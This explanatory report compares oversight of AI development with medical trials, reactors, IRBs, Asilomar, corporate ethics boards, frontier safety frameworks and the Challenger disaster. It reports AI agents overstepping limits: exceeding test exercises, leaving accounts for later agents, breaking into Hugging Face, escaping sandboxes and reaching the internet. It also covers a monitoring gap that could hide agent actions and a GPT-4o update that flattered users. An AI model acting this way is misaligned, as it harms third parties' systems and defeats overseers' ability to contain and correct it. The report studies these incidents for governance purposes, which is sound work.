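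Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, but this rate may not apply elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so success appeared to require going beyond the exercise. However, agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. It says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

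| Tester | First action | How the tester found out | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 July (Hugging Face break-in) | A security alarm on 19 July, then contact with Hugging Face | 21 July |
| Anthropic and Irregular, first three incidents | April | A review begun on 23 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic and Irregular, fourth incident | January | A search for more records in August | September |
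| AISI | 25 July | A security alarm on 28 July | 4 August |

The organisations disclosed the incidents within about a week of realising what had happened, except for Anthropic's fourth. The longest delays came earlier, while nobody knew there was anything to disclose. In its August report, OpenAI also disclosed that agents in an unrelated training run had acted on Hugging Face without permission on 26 May, three months earlier.

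### Precautions from medicine and reactors

Drug researchers now often treat one person first and wait before treating others. According to METR, OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to begin more cautiously. Before the main test, they should have the model try to escape from its sandbox, with no internet access and under close human supervision.

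Starting with a small test should reveal a weak sandbox but may not reveal rare behaviour. The drug TGN1412 harmed all six men who received it, so treating one would have been enough to reveal the danger. Anthropic's first review found about one harmful run in 23,500, and a trial of 100 such runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Testing a single agent also could not have revealed what happened at OpenAI, where agents built on one another's discoveries.

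Reactor operators use a method better suited to this problem, bringing a new reactor to full power in steps and reviewing the results at each step. After the break-in, OpenAI similarly held back its largest planned training run and carried out smaller ones first.

Both companies have also adopted stopping rules. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after an alarm of the most serious kind unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. That rule might have ended the test two weeks before the break-in, if OpenAI had classed the 27 June alarm as serious enough. Anthropic's rule depends less on judgement in the moment. When its new monitor detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

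US nuclear plants must evaluate any test that their safety analysis does not cover, and they need the regulator's approval if the test would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. AI developers have adopted similar checks without the requirement for outside approval. Anthropic wants testers to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and the tasks are solvable. It also wants them to tell the model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, which may be untrue. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable and will allow internet access only when someone has justified it. On 1 October, AISI reported the changes it had made and the work that remained.

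AI developers are furthest behind on independent monitoring. Large drug trials often have a committee of outsiders who see the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. In AI, outsiders have mostly become involved after the tests. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with wide access to records and staff. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish whether training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it, which could take weeks or months. Under the new rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, the organisation running a test still decides whether to stop it.

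## Ethical review, from hospital boards to technology companies

Medicine acquired ethical review boards largely because doctors had abused people in experiments. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied about 400 Black men with syphilis near Tuskegee, Alabama, while letting them believe they were receiving proper treatment. Congress responded in 1974 by passing a law on research review boards. Geneticists and technology companies have since set up their own reviews, usually with weaker powers.

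### How an institutional review board works

An IRB gets involved when a project meets the definitions of "research" and "human subject" in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Research is a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which applies beyond the case at hand. A human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with, or whose identifiable private information they use. These rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The FDA has similar rules for drug trials, regardless of who funds them.

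Suppose a psychologist with a federal grant wants to test whether talking to a chatbot for a month makes 200 lonely students less lonely. She sends her research plan and consent form to her university's review board. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no connection to the university. A member with a stake in the study may answer the board's questions about it but cannot otherwise take part in the review.

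The board first looks at consent. The form has to begin with the facts most likely to affect a student's decision, in language the student can follow, and nobody may pressure students to join. If the psychologist also grades them, the board may want somebody else to recruit them. She has to keep the risks as low as she can, and they must be reasonable compared with the benefits to the students and the value of what she might learn. The board could require a counsellor on call in case the chatbot mishandles a suicidal student. She must also choose subjects fairly, so she cannot pick people merely because they are poor and will find it hard to refuse.

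Some low-risk studies are exempt, and the chair or another experienced member can approve others without a meeting. Any other study needs a majority vote of the members present at a meeting. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has rejected. Once the study begins, the board can suspend or end it if the psychologist breaks the conditions or a student suffers unexpected serious harm. It can also send an observer, or check with someone other than the psychologist that she hasn't changed the study.

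The board may use these strong powers only on a narrow question. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". It would protect the 200 students but ignore the possibility that chatbot companies will use the findings to make millions of people dependent on their products.

### Why most AI development falls outside the rules

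Now suppose a company tries two versions of a chatbot on two million customers and keeps whichever one they use for longer. This is a similar experiment on 10,000 times as many people, but it normally doesn't need IRB review. The company wants to improve its product rather than contribute to general knowledge, and no federal agency funds or regulates the work.

Most other AI development fits the definitions even less. Developers train models largely on text written by people they never interact with, and a safety evaluation usually examines the model rather than a person. Exceptions include trials of AI medical devices, which the FDA's rules cover, and the trial with 153 laboratory novices, which clearly studied people. Maryland also extends the Common Rule to human-subjects research in the state regardless of funding. But releasing a chatbot to the public is not legally research, even if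 the company learns a great deal from it.

Extending the Common Rule to every AI release would not fix this by itself. IRBs are supposed to leave out long-range effects, which include much of what people fear from AI, such as lost jobs or mass surveillance.

### Asilomar and review by scientists

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying the wrong genes might escape and make people ill. Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, feared she might have "created a monster that killed a million people", according to the history magazine Distillations. In July 1974, Berg and other leading scientists publicly called for a pause in certain experiments. They had no legal power to enforce it, but researchers generally complied.

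The following February, about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended resuming most of the work, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

They described four levels of laboratory precautions. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at work. The second level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. The third required lower air pressure in the laboratory, so that air would leak in rather than out. At the highest, workers passed through airlocks and showered before leaving, and the exhaust air from the safety cabinets was burned or filtered.

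For riskier experiments, the scientists also wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. If a researcher carried some home on a sleeve, the bacteria would probably die. This second barrier did not depend on the researcher being careful. The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or genes for toxins.

Berg and colleagues admitted that their first estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". They therefore recommended starting with strict standards and adjusting them as knowledge improved. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines modeled on the Asilomar recommendations in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as the work proved safer than many had feared. Today's AI safety frameworks similarly tie safeguards to the level of danger.

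The main criticism of Asilomar is that the scientists chose which questions to discuss. They left out human genetic engineering and deliberate misuse. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that they focused "on the means, not the ends". A group of critical scientists stayed away and sent an open letter demanding that the public take part directly. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of self-regulation by scientists, not any particular rule.

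Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggest that a broader meeting could have settled the urgent question of laboratory safety, though defenders of the narrower one say it would have got lost in larger questions. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents without expertise in the field to examine it. The residents were able to understand the dispute, and after months of hearings they let the work go ahead with some extra precautions. The delay was tolerable.

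### What Jesse Gelsinger's reviewers did not know

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which doctors used a modified virus to carry a working gene into the liver. It was a Phase 1 trial to find a safe dose, so he could not expect to benefit. The virus triggered a massive immune reaction, and he died four days after receiving it.

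The FDA, two hospital review boards and the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee had all approved the trial in which Gelsinger died, according to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*. The NIH committee had voted 12 to 1 in favour, with four abstentions. Some of its members disliked testing on people with mild disease and infusing the virus straight into the liver's blood supply. The researchers agreed to infuse it elsewhere, but the FDA later asked them to switch back, and nobody told the committee.

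The reviewers also lacked other information. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver damage serious enough to require pausing the trial under its own rules, but the researchers did not immediately notify the FDA. Monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus at a dose roughly 15 times higher than Gelsinger's, and the consent form did not mention these deaths. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver was working too poorly for him to qualify for the trial.

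The trial's sponsor, James Wilson, had a financial interest in the work. He and his family owned 30% of Genovo, which had the right to sell his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. The university owned shares too. Its conflict-of-interest committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995 and let Wilson keep his stock, provided he had no vote in the company. The draft minutes of one of the committee's meetings include a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes do not.

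The US government later accused the researchers and their institutions of making false statements to the FDA, the NIH and the review boards. They denied this. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a Washington hospital each paid just over $500,000 to settle, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005). Wilson said money had not influenced clinical decisions, and the university maintained that nobody could have foreseen the death. Even if both claims are sincere, a researcher who owns part of a company should not help decide whether liver damage is bad enough to report.

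The problem extended beyond one university. After the death, officials reminded gene-transfer researchers of their duty to report serious side effects, and the NIH received nearly 700 reports, some of them about earlier deaths. In 2000, the University of Pennsylvania had more than 3,900 studies on people under way. The office that ran its review boards had only five full-time employees in 1998 and 23 by 2005.

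### How He Jiankui evaded review

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. An official investigation found that He Jiankui had forged ethical review papers and recruited eight couples, as Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) recount in *Making sense of it all*. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so his team had other people take the blood tests in their place.

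He Jiankui had claimed that a hospital ethics committee in Shenzhen approved the study. The hospital denied reviewing it and said the signatures were forged, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. The court also found that He had deceived the doctors who implanted the embryos, the South China Morning Post reported in *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

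A real committee would have had many reasons to object. The consent form called the project AIDS vaccine research. The team washed the father's sperm but apparently did not tell couples that this step could prevent infection without gene editing. He Jiankui also hid his stakes in genetics companies from the couples. Neither girl ended up with the exact mutation he wanted, and the procedure made unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA.

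A court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Chen and colleagues think others share the blame. China had rewarded him generously for pursuing scientific firsts, its rules against implanting edited embryos were not legally binding, and many scientists abroad knew what he intended. A committee cannot review a study that nobody submits, so a colleague who hears of such a plan may be the only person able to stop it.

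### Reviewers chosen by the company

Technology companies are free to design their own ethical reviews, and four of them show how much the designs differ.

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw by hiding some of their friends' happy or unhappy posts. People who saw fewer happy posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The effect was tiny, but when the results appeared in 2014, many users were angry that nobody had asked for their consent. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked on the study, had decided that its IRB did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later expressed concern about consent, while acknowledging that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Facebook then trained its researchers in ethics and set up a group of employees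 to review sensitive studies.

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI in March 2019 and abolished it nine days later, before it had met. One member had already withdrawn, and more than 2,500 employees had signed a petition against another, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The council was supposed to meet four times that year, which seems too few for a company of Google's size, even without the dispute.

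Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a more serious ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members pleaded with Axon not to respond by putting such drones in schools, but its chief executive announced plans to do so. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

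Microsoft requires its employees to report planned uses of AI that could deny someone a job or a loan, injure people or threaten human rights. Its Office of Responsible AI then reviews the reports. The company says it received more than 900 of them between 2019 and 2023, so these reviews are routine.

| Reviewers | Who appointed them | What they saw | Could they block a product? |
|---|---|---|---|
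| IRB, for comparison | The research institution, under federal rules on membership | Every study the rules cover, if researchers submit it honestly | They can block a study |
| Facebook's research review group | Facebook, from its own staff | Studies that employees or managers referred to it | It could refuse a study, but ordinary product changes mostly went elsewhere |
| Google's external council | Google | Nothing | No |
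| Axon's ethics board | Axon, from outside the company | Some products in development, but not the full school plan in time to review it | No |
| Microsoft's sensitive-uses reviewers | Microsoft, from its own staff | Uses that employees reported | Yes, though senior executives have the last word |

The outsiders listed in the table could not block anything, and those who had some power worked for the company. An IRB, by contrast, has at least one outsider with a vote.

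### What ethics staff say about their work

Members of Axon's board could resign in public without losing a salary, but employees who work on ethics have more to lose. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on one researcher's interviews with 25 people. Most worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies, while four worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics.

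Ethics workers generally found their colleagues friendly. One, whom the study calls Kate, said people told her they were happy to help. But executives often gave ethics workers little authority or money, so the workers had to persuade product teams one by one.

Ali and colleagues describe three obstacles to ethics work. The companies organised their work around launching products, so concerns that might delay a launch risked being ignored. The companies also rewarded staff for measurable results, such as a 2% increase in sales from a new feature, and ethics workers cannot easily count the people a product would have harmed. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff depended on, so someone might spend six months winning over a product manager who was then replaced. People who raised problems therefore took a personal risk, which was greater for those from marginalised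 backgrounds.

Ali and colleagues' sample is small and not random. They contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements. Frustrated people may have been more willing to talk, or the most frightened may have stayed silent, so the study could overstate or understate the obstacles. In a 2021 study, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations and also found that organisations often left responsible AI work to motivated individuals. Two small studies cannot show how common these obstacles are, but they explain how a company can employ sincere ethics staff and still ignore them.

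### Review bodies at AI companies

Most leading AI companies have safety committees to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, but few have anything like a board that asks whether a product is acceptable to the people it affects.

Google DeepMind comes closest with its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group that considers ethics as well as safety. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body there, if any, can halt a release without the agreement of top executives. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which its leaders can overrule. In October 2025 it added a council of eight outside experts on well-being, who advise on matters such as how ChatGPT should respond to someone in distress. OpenAI said it would remain responsible for the decisions. Anthropic has a trust whose members can choose most of the company's directors, but the trust does not review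 individual products.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no clear governance structure at Z.ai. It urged DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral to publish a governance structure. None of the nine companies in its Index is known to have an ethics board that includes outsiders and can block a release.

### Whether ethics boards are for show

Critics call corporate review "ethics washing", meaning that a company exaggerates its concern to protect its reputation. Ali and colleagues use a less accusatory term from sociology, "decoupling", for a gap between an organisation's published policies and what its staff do. Decoupling can happen without anyone lying, because executives can believe in their principles and still reward only the people who launch products on time.

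Some ethical reviews at technology companies have changed decisions, so the claim that such reviews exist only for show is too strong. Axon kept face recognition off its cameras after its ethics board objected. Microsoft refused to sell face recognition to a California police department that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped. Reuters reported in 2021 that reviewers at Google had rejected a plan to use AI to help a financial company decide whom to lend to. The claim does fit Google's council, which had famous members but no power.

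These refusals do not show that the reviews usually work, though, because companies benefit from publicizing the deals they turned down but not the objections they ignored. Each refusal also concerned only one customer or feature, and none threatened a company's main business. The refusals may also be temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, six years after the company's ethics board had advised against it.

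Axon's board had voted against armed drones, but its advice had no legal force. The resignations achieved what the vote had not, because the company could not easily ignore nine experts criticising it in the news. Public resignation therefore gives a board real power, though the board can use it only once.

### Whether bans on military work lasted

A company can easily keep its ethical limits when nobody is offering money to cross them. AI companies' bans on military work are a better test of whether companies will keep their limits, because governments became eager customers.

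In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those promises in February 2025. OpenAI had deleted the words "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses a year earlier, and the public learned of it from journalists. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies in November 2024. The Future of Life Institute also counts Anthropic among the companies that reversed course, while xAI and Mistral seek defence work.

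The companies can defend dropping the bans. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, a view someone could sincerely reach after watching Russia invade Ukraine. Armies also use AI for harmless work, such as translating documents and ordering spare parts, which a total ban would rule out. But the new policies were also profitable. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. None of the companies had given an outside board the power to veto the change, so they could drop the bans without outside approval.

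Narrower limits have held up somewhat better. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the best evidence that an AI company will keep an ethical limit at real cost.

Keeping a limit in a contract does not ensure that the customer respects it. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an attack during the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. His answer may be correct under the company's rules, but it shows how little those rules require. Microsoft had a similar problem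 in 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit only after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

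## Who decides whether to release, delay or stop

After an AI model has been tested, the decision to release it, delay it or stop work on it belongs mainly to the chief executive at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's safety framework sets out who advises the chief executive and who, if anyone, can overturn the decision.

### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model does unexpectedly well on hacking tests, staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or needs more testing. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

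Staff then write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can recommend releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

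The group cannot stop a release, because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can reject its advice. Leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. The same leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, so they could replace a persistent objector fairly quickly. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require it to approve releases in advance. To prevent harm, the directors would have to notice a mistake and correct it in time.

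Letting leaders bypass the group allows OpenAI to act fast. If staff discover that a model is giving out instructions for a weapon, the chief executive can switch it off without waiting for the group. But the exception also covers releases, and OpenAI could have limited it to decisions that make the outcome safer.

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the safety framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then judge whether the report is good enough and how it should affect the company's plans. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

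Anthropic's board and the trust that can choose most of its directors normally see the report only after it has been approved. They have to approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would be dangerous anyway. At least 200 employees also see the full report, which means many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

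Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. For models at those levels, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the framework, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. Since September 2025, the company has also required these reviews before some large internal rollouts (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

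As written, this is stricter than OpenAI's process, because a model cannot be released if the approving body does nothing. But outsiders need to know who sits on that body and whether it can refuse the chief executive. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its governance section as thin and its outside accountability as limited.

### How the frameworks scored

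Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all 12 |
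|---|---|---|
| Governance, including who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The criteria come partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, so they may be unfair to a young industry. An AI company could write down the highest chance of disaster it will accept, but without failure records like those for reactors, it would struggle to show that a new model's risk was below that limit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. One of them, Siméon Campos, had also helped write the standard they applied.

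The objection is much weaker for governance. A company needs no new science to appoint a senior risk officer or to have internal auditors check that staff follow the rules. Yet the median score for having such an officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Higher scores were also possible, because AI companies had already adopted every practice that counts towards the 54% figure.

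There is also an argument for holding a young industry to a stricter standard. Aviation became safer partly by learning from crashes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI disasters could be irreversible or global.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They are also out of date for two of the leading developers, because Google DeepMind has since revised its framework and Anthropic has rewritten the one that scored 34%.

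### A flattering update and three dangerous models

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praising bad ideas and encouraging those who were angry or impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in a public account that May. The update had passed the company's standard tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, and so no score to weigh against the favourable user data. It released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

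The user data was especially poor evidence about this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks made the problem worse. The testers' vague unease was therefore more informative than the much larger amount of favourable user data. The Safety Advisory Group would probably not have caught the mistake, because the framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the user data looks good.

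In August 2026, a test result left OpenAI unable to rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level for hacking. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Staff reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced it the next day. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

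On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first OpenAI had placed at that level. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking features. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag legitimate work.

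It is hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own framework. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contained no such standard. OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it before the update. On 18 August, 11 days after its warning, OpenAI promised a revision.

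The company could argue that the new security requirements were the missing standard, so it needed to halt only the work that fell short of them. That reading is possible, but most people who read the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a complete stop. Even the existing standard for High models is hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that "sufficiently" minimising a risk could describe the right safeguards for any level of danger.

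OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI may have found this harder to fix than Astra's hacking ability, because a company can restrict a hacking tool to people it trusts, but a model that exceeds its instructions may do so even for them.

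Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. The company's framework has no capability threshold for hacking, so this was a voluntary precaution. A company can therefore be more careful than its framework requires, though outsiders could not have relied on this precaution in advance.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the company could not put the required safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards it already had.

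Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, and that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

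Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, and that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. The wording of the 2025 policy gave readers good reason for that impression.

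Critics worry about every company reasoning this way. Stelling and colleagues warned before the rewrite that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could weaken their standards together. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. Each can truthfully say that three points would remain if it stopped, but if all four continue for that reason, the total risk stays at four points.

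Anthropic's argument could still be right if its departure would make the others less careful. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so outsiders should want more than its assurance. The requirement that the board and the trust approve helps a little.

OpenAI has a similar exception that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival. That last condition is weak if the rival has almost no protections.

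### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, mostly in response to incidents. Right after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

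These precautions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. In mid-August, a significant amount of work on Astra still had to be moved to more secure systems.

The next pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

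The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A difficult route could still exist, and that possibility matters more as models improve.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses found in a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

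Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities over the summer and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI itself decided when to end its training pauses. When the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, however, the company needs the agency's agreement to resume. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop for days or weeks and remain competitive, but they are weaker evidence that one would stop for a year.

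### Legal duties and the White House accord

Some of these voluntary promises now have legal counterparts.

| Place | Binding from | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test models that pose systemic risk, reduce the risk and report serious incidents |
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents |
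| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | 2028 | Pay for annual independent audits |

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. Of the powers in these laws, this one comes closest to giving an outsider the final decision, but the Commission would normally use it only after release.

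California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than the maximum fine every hour. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because "we may consider halting development" is much harder to violate than "we will halt development."

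Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their broader ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules, but it still bases its internal decisions on its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its policy. A company might therefore break a promise in its best-known safety document without breaking the law.

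OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee. If the companies hire auditors by the end of the year, as promised, outside audits will begin more than a year before Illinois requires them. But these auditors would have no legal power to stop a release.

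## How organisations come to neglect safety

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where the seals meant to hold back hot gas had failed. NASA had known about damage to these seals for more than four years.

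Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty kept the heat away from them. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

### Damage that became acceptable

A test in 1977 showed that the joint did not work as its designers had intended. Under pressure, the metal parts moved apart instead of together, which loosened the rings. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent to his own superiors. The Presidential Commission found no reply to them.

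The Shuttle began flying in 1981, and the first damage appeared on its second flight.

| Launch | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring a little over a quarter of an inch thick | Did not mention it at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted it, because calculations put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inches and a ring cut to a depth of 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory |
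| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in two joints between cases, and heat had reached one backup ring | Accepted it, citing the short exposure and the backup ring |
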